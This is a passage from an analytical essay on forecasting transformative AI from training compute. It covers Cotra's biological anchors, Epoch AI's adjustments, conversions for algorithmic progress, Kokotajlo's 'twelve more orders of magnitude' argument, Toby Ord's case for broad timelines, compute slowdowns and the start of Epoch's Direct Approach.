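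Rescaling each curve hides this loss, so Cotra accounts for it when she weights the hypotheses. She describes the evidence against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, but losing 30% of its probability multiplies its weight by only 0.7. That would reduce a starting weight of 7% to about 5%, the weight she chose.

A reader remembered from an early presentation of the model that the combined curve had two separate peaks before truncation, and asked her whether that was right. She replied that the lifetime hypothesis had assumed a single human lifetime of computation at the time. The published version assumes about 1,000 lifetimes, which moves the hypothesis closer to the others and leaves only a modest bump in the untruncated curve. The factor of 1,000 therefore smoothed the final curve more than the truncation did.

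The efficient-markets argument has a weakness, since companies don't pay for training runs that they don't expect to work. But developers have since scaled training runs through the whole sloping range of compute, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and the results support Cotra's decision to discount that range.

### Epoch AI's adjustment

Epoch AI made a similar correction in its 2023 interactive model, when the largest training run was about 10²⁵ FLOP. It treats the arrival of TAI as a Poisson process, in which an event has a certain chance of happening in each short interval of time. The rate depends on the compute in use. If T is the requirement and C the size of current runs, TAI arrives at a rate of

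(C / T)^0.3 per year.

Runs of size T therefore produce TAI after one year on average. Epoch AI enters the history of AI as eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. The chance of seeing no TAI in all that time is

exp[−8 × (10¹⁷/T)^0.3 − 2 × (10²³/T)^0.3 − (10²⁵/T)^0.3].

This is the share of the original probability that the model keeps before rescaling. The two adjustments compare as follows, though Cotra's levels assume 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI's assume those of 2023:

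| Required compute | Share Cotra keeps | Share Epoch AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% | 22% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100% | 68% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 100% | 91% |

Epoch AI's version accounts for time as well as compute. A second year at 10²⁵ FLOP without TAI would lower the share of probability kept at that level from 22% to 8%, whereas the share under Cotra's rule would not change. Epoch AI's version also removes a third of the probability at 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more compute than anyone had used. Epoch AI says the exponent of 0.3 "merely determines the smoothing of the update", but with an exponent of 1 the model would keep 99% of the probability at 10²⁷ FLOP.

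### The hazard per order of magnitude

After the correction, a forecaster can ask how likely the next tenfold increase in compute is to succeed. Let F(x) be the probability, before any failures, that 10ˣ FLOP would be enough. The next order of magnitude holds F(x + 1) − F(x) of the original probability, and 1 − F(x) remains once 10ˣ has failed. The hazard is the ratio of the two:

h(x) = [F(x + 1) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)].

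A log-uniform prior from 10²³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP covers 18 orders of magnitude, so the hazard (the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough, given that less compute was not) starts at 1/18, or 5.6%. Once 10²⁹ FLOP has failed, 12 orders of magnitude remain and the hazard is 1/12, or 8.3%. A bell curve centred on 10³⁵ FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude puts 2.3% of its probability below 10²⁹ FLOP and 4.8% below 10³⁰. Its hazard after 10²⁹ has failed is the 2.5% between those two levels divided by the 97.7% above 10²⁹, or about 2.6%.

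| Highest level that has failed | Log-uniform prior | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| 10³² FLOP | 11% | 11% |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 17% | 26% |

If training runs up to 10²⁹ FLOP have failed to produce human-level AI, the log-uniform forecaster rules out a third of their original probability, while the other forecaster rules out only 2%. Both now have a median close to 10³⁵ FLOP, but the log-uniform forecaster gives the next order of magnitude three times as much probability. Their disagreement about the next few years comes entirely from the shape of the lower tail, where nobody has direct evidence. For both forecasters, the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough rises as lower levels fail, whereas under Davidson's evolutionary anchor it would fall.

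### Why one failed run is weak evidence

These hazards assume that a level of compute has failed as soon as somebody has used it. But Cotra defines required compute as the amount that would suffice after two to five years of engineering, with suitable data and training environments, so a run that finished last month can't yet rule out the level of compute it used.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI then built GPT-5 with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the company had learned to get more out of post-training, the stage that follows a network's main training on text. It applied the method to a smaller model because doing so at GPT-4.5's scale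 would have taken more time and compute, and it was under strong market pressure. GPT-4.5's reception is therefore weak evidence of what its level of compute could achieve.

Developers can also keep getting better systems from a compute level long after the first training run at that level. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, suggests that OpenAI probably built GPT-4o, then o3, then GPT-5.1 on the same base network. The later two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

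Outsiders also learn about runs late. Epoch AI accounts for companies using a model's research compute several months before releasing it. Products built on the model appear even later. Epoch AI's Poisson model accounts for some of these delays by counting years at each compute level, whereas simply truncating at the largest run does not account for any of them.

### Converting the largest run into 2020 terms

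Nobody has published the compute used for the largest training runs of 2026. The largest known figure Epoch AI lists is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably used more. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that it was OpenAI's biggest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, which PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation.

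Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million chips of this generation could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, at 30% of their maximum speed. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* separately estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest runs of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumed length of the run, since a run twice as long would use twice as much compute. As recently as September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) was asking forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027.

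The figure must be converted before it can go into Cotra's distribution, because algorithms have improved for six years and each FLOP now achieves more. Cotra applies the same reasoning forward from 2020 when she excludes requirements below 10²³ FLOP for that year but notes that distributions for later years may include them.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues use the falling prices of open models to estimate a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares these estimates with a guess of fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and notes that all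 three are close.

Other estimates are much higher. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gains of tenfold or more each year are possible, but relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks which model reached each score on an index of AI ability with the least training compute.

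The next table applies each rate for six years to a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column shows how much of the six-hypothesis mixture lies below the result, using the same bell curves as before.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Largest run of 2026 in 2020 terms | Share of the mixture below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, about 1.3× a year | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9% |
| Halving every 14 months | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 12% |
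| Halving every 8 months | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 17% |
| *The Price of Progress*, 3× a year | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 18% |
| Halving every 5 months | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 26% |
| 10× a year | 10³³ FLOP | 36% |
| MIRI, 60× a year | 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 66% |

About 10³⁰ FLOP is a reasonable central figure. The conversion in the last row is doubtful because the compute needed to match an existing ability may fall much faster than the compute needed to reach a new one, and the rate of decline may not have stayed the same since 2020.

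The estimate may also be too high because it includes gains from better data. *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Cotra's definition already assumes developers have the data they need, so that part of the gain should not count. If data accounted for half of the three orders of magnitude, the largest run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP under her definition.

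### The adjustment for late 2026

Applying Cotra's rule with new numbers would remove everything below 10³⁰ FLOP and discount the four orders of magnitude above it. The discount made sense in 2020, when companies could have spent thousands of times more than AlphaStar cost, but it no longer does. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $3 billion. A run 10,000 times larger would cost more than $30 trillion, so the fact that nobody has tried one is no evidence about whether it would work.

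The adjustment should instead slope below the largest run, across compute levels that developers have had some time to work with but not enough to rule out. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites growth in effective compute of 10.7 times a year, which implies that developers reached about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms five years ago. Cotra's definition allows up to five years of engineering, so a gradual adjustment can remove all the probability below 10²⁵ FLOP, none above 10³⁰, and a steadily falling share in between.

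| | Cotra, 2020 | Gradual adjustment, 2026 | Everything below 10³⁰ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| None of the six | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Probability that 10³¹ FLOP is enough | 23% | 15% | 6% |

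Cotra's weights already account for the failures up to 2020, so this adjustment counts some evidence twice, mainly against the lifetime hypothesis. The error is small because that hypothesis has little weight.

Six years without TAI change the weights surprisingly little. Most of the mixture's probability was always above 10³⁰ FLOP, so this outcome in 2026 is roughly as expected. The treatment of recent runs matters more. The gradual adjustment still leaves a 10% chance that developers have already reached a sufficient level of compute but have yet to make full use of it, while the complete cut rules this out.

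If all the probability on compute levels that have already been tried is removed, the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough for human-level AI is 6% under the mixture, 9% under the log-uniform prior and 5% under the bell curve. If compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, these are also roughly the probabilities for the next twelve months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth Cotra expected at a factor of 3.6 a year, and at that rate the same order of magnitude would have taken about 1.8 years.

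The same essay makes the stronger claim that the short-horizon hypothesis, which is based on a horizon of seconds, is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But Cotra's horizon describes the training data, and a finished model can do much longer tasks, as OpenAI's Dota system did. The hypothesis also has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, about ten times the central estimate for the largest run so far, and it keeps three quarters of its weight even under the complete cut.

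### Whether TAI is still absent

All these adjustments assume that TAI has not arrived, but some people in the industry now say that AGI has. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though Axios reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this remark as a sign that the term has become marketing.

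Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it does, but he means an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that AGI is close and calls language models "deeply flawed imitators".

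Test results don't settle whether AGI has been reached. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with supporting software that was unavailable to rival developers, and 62.7% with neutral software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the real world's open-ended complexity.

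Evidence from ordinary work is more relevant to Davidson's definition of AGI, which covers virtually any cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard the researchers would expect of an employee. This is a test by one employer, but a system that met Davidson's definition should have passed it.

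The case is clearer for TAI. Cotra expects it to raise world economic growth to about 30% a year, and neither Brockman nor Huang claims that anything like this has begun. The premise therefore still holds for the TAI distributions, regardless of what people call Astra.

Slow growth is weaker evidence about Astra itself, because a sufficiently capable model could exist for some time before businesses reorganised around it. If Astra did turn out to be transformative, the forecaster would instead keep only the part of the mixture below about 10³⁰ FLOP, which would raise the short-horizon hypothesis from 20% to 45% and the lifetime hypothesis from 5% to 20%. A forecaster who thinks Astra has a 10% chance of being transformative should give this curve a weight of 10% and the curve for failure the other 90%.

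## Daniel Kokotajlo's argument from twelve more orders of magnitude

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that wide uncertainty about the compute needed for human-level AI makes an early date fairly likely. If a forecaster's estimate spans twenty orders of magnitude, some of the probability belongs to the next few, and developers were quickly increasing the compute they used.

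After experimenting with the spreadsheet version of Cotra's model for a few months, Kokotajlo found that his dates differed from hers mainly because he and Cotra distributed the probability for required compute differently. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he turned this disagreement into a question people could answer without studying her model. If computers had suddenly become 10¹² times more powerful in 2020, with no change in algorithms, how likely is it that somebody would have built TAI soon afterwards?

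He imagined five things that developers might do with so much compute:

- OmegaStar, a network like AlphaStar but the size of a human brain, trained on a huge range of games and on text.
- Amp(GPT-7), a language model far larger than GPT-3, whose copies divide big tasks among themselves.
- Crystal Nights, a simulated evolution of artificial animals, selected for intelligence.
- Skunkworks, an automated search through engineering designs, tested in detailed physical simulations.
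- Neuromorph, a simulation of a scanned brain, with machine learning to fill in whatever the scan misses.

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, so twelve more orders of magnitude would be about 10³⁵ FLOP. In the earlier reconstruction of Cotra's mixture, 49% of the probability lies below that level, so her answer is about 50%. Kokotajlo thought TAI would be very likely with that much compute, and he often used 80% to illustrate the implications of this view.

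He was confident because larger models had improved steadily on tests and had also gained abilities that nobody trained them for, such as learning a task from a few examples. Joe Carlsmith was less sure that scaling up existing methods would produce transformative systems. He pointed to DeepMind's results for its language model Gopher, where extra size helped less with mathematics, logic and common sense. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but partly because of new training methods, so their progress doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.

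They also disagreed about Crystal Nights. Kokotajlo suggested that breeding fewer than a trillion chimpanzees for intelligence might produce a species like ours, and that OmegaStar might provide a starting point about as smart as a chimpanzee. Carlsmith replied that reaching chimpanzee-level intelligence was a large part of the problem. He added that OmegaStar might seem smarter than a chimpanzee in conversation, but so might GPT-3, because chimpanzees can't talk.

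### From twelve orders of magnitude to six

Adam Shimi and his co-reviewers objected that the thought experiment mattered only if developers could soon obtain 10¹² times more compute. Kokotajlo expected growth of at most about six orders of magnitude in the short term, including the effect of better algorithms. He argued that anyone who thinks twelve would very probably be enough should also take seriously the possibility that six would be.

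The simplest version of the inference spreads the 80% evenly:

80% ÷ 12 = 6.7% for each order of magnitude

6 × 6.7% = 40% within the first six.

Carlsmith objected that this assumes a log-uniform distribution over the twelve orders of magnitude. A forecaster can avoid concentrating all the probability near the twelfth without spreading it evenly, so assigning 80% by the twelfth does not require assigning 40% by the sixth.

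Kokotajlo's reply to this kind of objection was to draw a distribution for somebody who accepts the 80% but wants to put as little as possible on early dates. It gives 1% to the first order of magnitude, 2% to the second, 3% to the third, and so on. If the pattern continues to the twelfth, the sums are:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21% within the first six

21 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 78% within all twelve.

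Even this reluctant forecaster gives TAI about a 20% chance within six orders of magnitude, an increase Kokotajlo thought might take until 2030. He also considered the distribution unreasonable because it leaves only 22% for everything beyond the twelfth order of magnitude, so the probability has to drop steeply just after its peak. He asked how anybody could be so much more confident that TAI would take eleven more orders of magnitude than that it would take thirteen.

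A bell curve can meet the same conditions without such a drop. If it is centred on nine additional orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 3.6, it also puts 20% within six and 80% within twelve. The eleventh order of magnitude gets 10% and the thirteenth gets 7%. Narrower curves leave even less for the first six:

| Distribution with about 80% within twelve orders of magnitude | Probability within six |
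|---|---|
| Even spread | 40% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 4 | 25% |
| Rising by one percentage point each time | 21% |
| Cotra's mixture, scaled up to 80% | 20% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 12% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 | 2% |

The objection to steep drops therefore doesn't establish a minimum of 20%. Kokotajlo has another argument that fits the table better. He thinks anyone who puts more than 60% of the probability between seven and twelve orders of magnitude is overconfident, and the last two rows put more than that there. This is a judgement about how wide the distribution should be, and not everyone shares it. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, for example, uses a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

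The row for Cotra's mixture corresponds to Kokotajlo's own advice to keep the shape of her distribution over the first twelve orders of magnitude and raise the total probability in that range from 50% to 80%. In the reconstruction, 12% of the probability lies between 10²³ and 10²⁹ FLOP and 48% between 10²³ and 10³⁵. Raising the 48% to 80% raises the 12% to 20% and puts the median about nine orders of magnitude above 2020 levels. At the five or six orders of magnitude a decade that Kokotajlo expected, developers would reach that level between about 2035 and 2039, which agrees with his own calculation of the late 2030s.

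Carlsmith later said he had misread the argument as a general rule that the first six orders of magnitude deserve half the probability of the twelve. He accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for people who give the twelve an 80% probability, but he gave them 65%. He put 25% on 10²⁹ FLOP or less, and gave the powerful planning systems he was studying about a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Kokotajlo's figure for 2030 was 50%. Kokotajlo thought the difference hardly mattered for decisions, while Carlsmith thought it might matter a great deal.

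### Whether evidence about the far end affects the near end

Shimi raised a different doubt, asking why a scenario that requires 10¹² times more compute should change anyone's view of whether 10⁶ times more would be enough. He argued that an engineer's plan for building something with a trillion dollars doesn't show whether a million would be enough. The plan might even be evidence that a million isn't enough, because an engineer who had a million-dollar plan would have presented that one instead.

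Kokotajlo answered with an analogy about building a bridge. Someone who knows little about construction hears that a town is building a bridge, and thinks it could need anything from 10² to 10⁹ tons of steel. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. The town's bridge almost certainly needs less than a million, so the probability they had assigned to larger amounts must shift to smaller ones. If they had spread their probability evenly over the seven orders of magnitude, each had about 14%, and each of the four that remain now has 25%. Even the lowest becomes more likely, though the record gives no specific information about small bridges.

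Another critic showed that this redistribution can go wrong. In a game with two fair coins, the player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. An observer who sees that the second coin is heads can rule out a score of 3. Dividing its 25% between the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities would give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2, but each should get 50%. The second coin carries no information about the first, so the probability of a score of 1 stays at 50% and the whole 25% goes to a score of 2.

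Required compute could behave the same way. The critic based about 80% of his belief in very low requirements on unexpected effects, such as several techniques combining to produce far more than anybody predicted. Kokotajlo's five systems are about straightforward scaling, so they provide little evidence about such surprises. If the critic applied that 80/20 split to the 12% in the first six orders of magnitude of Cotra's curve, about ten points would stay fixed when he raised the total probability within twelve orders of magnitude from 48% to 80%, and the other two would nearly double. The first six orders of magnitude would then have about 14%, compared with 20% if the whole curve rose in proportion.

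Kokotajlo accepted that the redistribution isn't automatic. But he argued that any reason for thinking twelve orders of magnitude would be enough applies almost as well to eleven, and nearly as well to ten. He could have written similar scenarios for nine or six, each somewhat less convincing than the last. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that twelve would be enough should therefore give at least 50% to nine and at least 25% to six.

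This argument works better for some of the five systems than for others. A somewhat smaller language model can still do much of what a larger one does. Crystal Nights already had to produce intelligence with a millionth of the compute in Cotra's estimate for evolution, and Kokotajlo conceded that his own calculations are probably evidence against a version with only six extra orders of magnitude. The bridge example also assumes that the listener began with an even spread, so it cannot show that an even spread is right.

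### Whether probability should gather around specific estimates

In a related exchange, Kokotajlo proposed spreading probability evenly between the human-lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution figure of 10⁴¹. A critic asked why anyone would do this with an estimate for one method. If brute-force evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the probability for that method should form a bell curve around 10⁴¹. Its chance of working with only 10 to 100 simulated agents is much closer to zero than to the roughly 4% an even spread would give.

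Kokotajlo agreed about evolution, but he intended the even spread as a first approximation for all methods together, including many that need far less compute. He said it would be better to list the possible methods and give each its own bell curve, as Cotra does. However, the list may leave something out. Cotra's 10% for "none of the six" covers only requirements higher than her hypotheses imply, so it doesn't account for a method that needs little compute and that nobody has thought of.

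The critic also argued that compute might not be able to replace a missing idea. He compared AI developers to a company that wants to build self-replicating robots the size of molecules, has no good idea how to do it, and can make a thousand attempts. Those attempts probably wouldn't help much. Similarly, trying a thousand designs for brain-sized networks would find the right one only if scaling had already solved most of the problem. The critic himself expected AGI fairly soon, because he thought the remaining problems were small, but he disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether ignorance of the method justifies that expectation.

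A bell curve around 10⁴¹ FLOP with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude puts about 0.1% of its probability below 10²⁹. Almost all the probability on early dates then has to come from other methods, and a forecaster who cannot name a plausible one has little reason to give early dates much probability. Kokotajlo extended the distribution down to current levels because training runs had roughly reached the lifetime figure, which seemed to him a relevant milestone.

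### The estimate of 5% per order of magnitude

Other people reached a similar number without the twelve-order thought experiment. In September 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu published a long review of futurists' predictions. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu argued that futurists had a bad track record and that this casts doubt on current long-range forecasting. In an appendix, Luu criticised Cotra's model because making computers just six times cheaper seemed to raise the chance of TAI by 2100 from 34% to 52%.

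Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the discussion of Luu's review that same month, disclosing that Cotra was his wife. He explained that the 34% was for a world in which computers never became cheaper at all. The 52% was for an improvement of 144 × 6, or 864 times, which is almost three orders of magnitude. A further improvement of four orders of magnitude raised the probability to 78%. The increases are therefore:

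(52% − 34%) ÷ 3 = 6 percentage points per order of magnitude

(78% − 52%) ÷ 4 = 6.5 percentage points per order of magnitude.

Christiano considered the steady rise in probability unsurprising, because Cotra's model spreads the chance of transformative AI over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute. Her range of horizon lengths covers roughly the same range of compute as the gap between a human lifetime and evolution, so either gives around 5% per order of magnitude. He said this came to "a couple percent per year" at the time. That fits the pace in Cotra's report of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which at 5% each gives 2%.

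Kokotajlo thought the most plausible objection to the figure was that anyone can look at current AI systems and judge that they are already close to transforming the economy. The next most plausible was that anyone can judge that they probably aren't, which would count against short-term forecasts of 20% or more. Both objections replace the even spread with a direct assessment of what AI can do.

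Effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year. At that pace, the same 5% probability per order of magnitude amounts to 5% a year, or 25% over five years, compared with 10% over five years at the pace in Cotra's report. The probability for the next order of magnitude may now be somewhat higher than 5%, since it was up to 9% in the distributions in the previous section.

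### What happens if compute growth slows

Developers can't multiply their spending indefinitely, so the annual figure may not last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. METR tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them.

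Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. In the long run, this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute),

where the growth rates are logarithmic. Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the whole right-hand side halves. A slowdown in compute is therefore also a slowdown in algorithms.

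The second effect is easy to miss. Suppose hardware and spending together add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, and algorithms add another half. If growth in physical compute halves and algorithmic progress doesn't change, effective compute still grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. At 5% per order of magnitude, the annual probability falls from 5% to 3.75%. If algorithmic progress halves too, it falls to 2.5%.

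As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.91). Their estimate of γ is 0.454, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top. If they assume that human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

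They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the current trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

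A slowdown that begins in 2028 has the same effect on a broad distribution over compute. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for two years and by half as much for the next eight, it grows by six orders of magnitude over the decade instead of ten. With a 5% probability of TAI for each order of magnitude, the probability of TAI within the decade is 30% instead of 50%. The probability for the first two years remains 10%, while the probability for the following eight falls from 40% to 20%.

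The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms rapidly without more compute. If that happened, effective compute could keep growing quickly, or accelerate, despite a slowdown in hardware.

### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for a wide range of dates based on disagreement among informed people rather than on required compute. These people differ greatly about when transformative AI will arrive, and he thinks anyone with a narrow range must give too little weight to the chance that someone equally well informed sees the matter more clearly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* supports his description of the disagreement. It reports that the discussion now runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly left to people who expect current methods to fail.

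Ord also points out that the experts are uncertain. Kokotajlo has a reputation for predicting early dates, but his distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then, and his median is 2030. Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced even wider ranges, and the combined forecasts moved about 30% closer in one year. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

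That is close to the 25% that comes from five years of compute growing by an order of magnitude a year, with 5% assigned to each order of magnitude. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord gets his early probability largely from experts who already expect early dates. If three hypothetical forecasters give human-level AI a 50%, 10% and 3% chance of arriving in the next five years, their average is 21%, and nearly 17 points of that come from the first forecaster. If all three instead gave between 1% and 3%, the average would stay near 2% even if their medians differed by decades.

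Ord suggests that combining three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo developed his view partly by changing the inputs of Cotra's model, so agreement between those two is not fully independent support for a compute-based forecast.

Replies to Ord mostly accepted the wide range but disputed what to do about it. One reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said that taking other experts into account widened his distribution and moved its median later, but also raised his probability for very early dates. He still thought most people should plan for an early arrival, because early work has more influence and the risks are greater. Ord thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five or more years to pay off, such as founding a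 research field. By his figures, a five-year project has about an 80% chance of being ready in time.

Another reader objected that Ord's essay describes the event being forecast with several examples, including AI that could take over the world and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. These might happen years apart, so part of the spread in dates would come from people forecasting different events. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to verify but less useful for deciding when preparations must be complete.

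### When broad uncertainty makes an early date likely

Widening the distribution raises the chance of AGI soon for someone who expects a large compute requirement and lowers it for someone who expects a small one. With a median of 10³⁸ FLOP, widening a bell curve from a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude to five raises the probability that the requirement is below 10³⁴ FLOP from 2% to 21%. With a median of 10³² FLOP, the same change lowers that probability from 84% to 66%.

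The argument supports an early date only if the distribution also starts low. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude above 10³⁰ FLOP, the first five get 25%. An equally uncertain forecaster who has good reason to think that nothing below 10³⁵ FLOP would work gives those five no probability. The main biological reason for starting low is the lifetime figure, which depends on the assumption that a network can learn about as efficiently as a child.

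When training compute grows quickly, a modest probability per order of magnitude becomes a high probability per year. Kokotajlo used this to explain why his method wouldn't have produced false alarms in earlier decades. Before 2010, he said, training compute grew by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade. Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough, and spread that probability evenly across them, would have put the chance of human-level AI in the next decade at 7% to 13%. At the five or six orders of magnitude per decade that Kokotajlo expected in 2021, the same method gives 33% to 40%. He also doubted that anyone in 2010 would have had good reason to choose 80%, since nobody had yet measured how language models improve with size.

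Finally, the forecaster must have no strong reason to favour the far end. This was the centre of the dispute with Carlsmith, but it matters less now for those who accepted the 80%. By late 2026, effective compute had risen by about seven of the twelve orders of magnitude, going by the central estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms. Treating all seven as failures gives the following probabilities:

| Distribution in 2020 | Probability already used up | Next order of magnitude |
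|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 47% | 12.5% |
| Rising by one percentage point each time | 28% | 11% |
| Cotra's mixture, scaled up to 80% | 28% | 12% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 20% | 13% |
| Cotra's mixture, not scaled up | 17% | 6% |

The first four forecasters disagreed widely about the first six orders of magnitude and now nearly agree about the eighth. The last forecaster differs from them because she put the chance of success within twelve orders of magnitude at about 50% instead of 80%, so the forecasts now differ more over Kokotajlo's original question than over the shape of the curve.

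## Epoch's Direct Approach, which turns an upper bound into a distribution

Kokotajlo asked people to judge whether about 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for TAI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to calculate an answer from measurements of language models, without comparisons to the brain or evolution. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates the compute needed to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's. Epoch AI, where both worked, then built its interactive forecasting model around this method.

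The method assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent human is at least as competent as that human. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level. But a program can also play brilliantly in a way that no human would, so competence doesn't require imitation. The compute needed for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

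### From prediction errors to compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how much the actual next token surprises it on average. Researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, which Barnett and Besiroglu interpret as the unpredictability of the text itself. The excess, L − E, measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, who knows the exact probabilities and weighs them by Bayes' rule.

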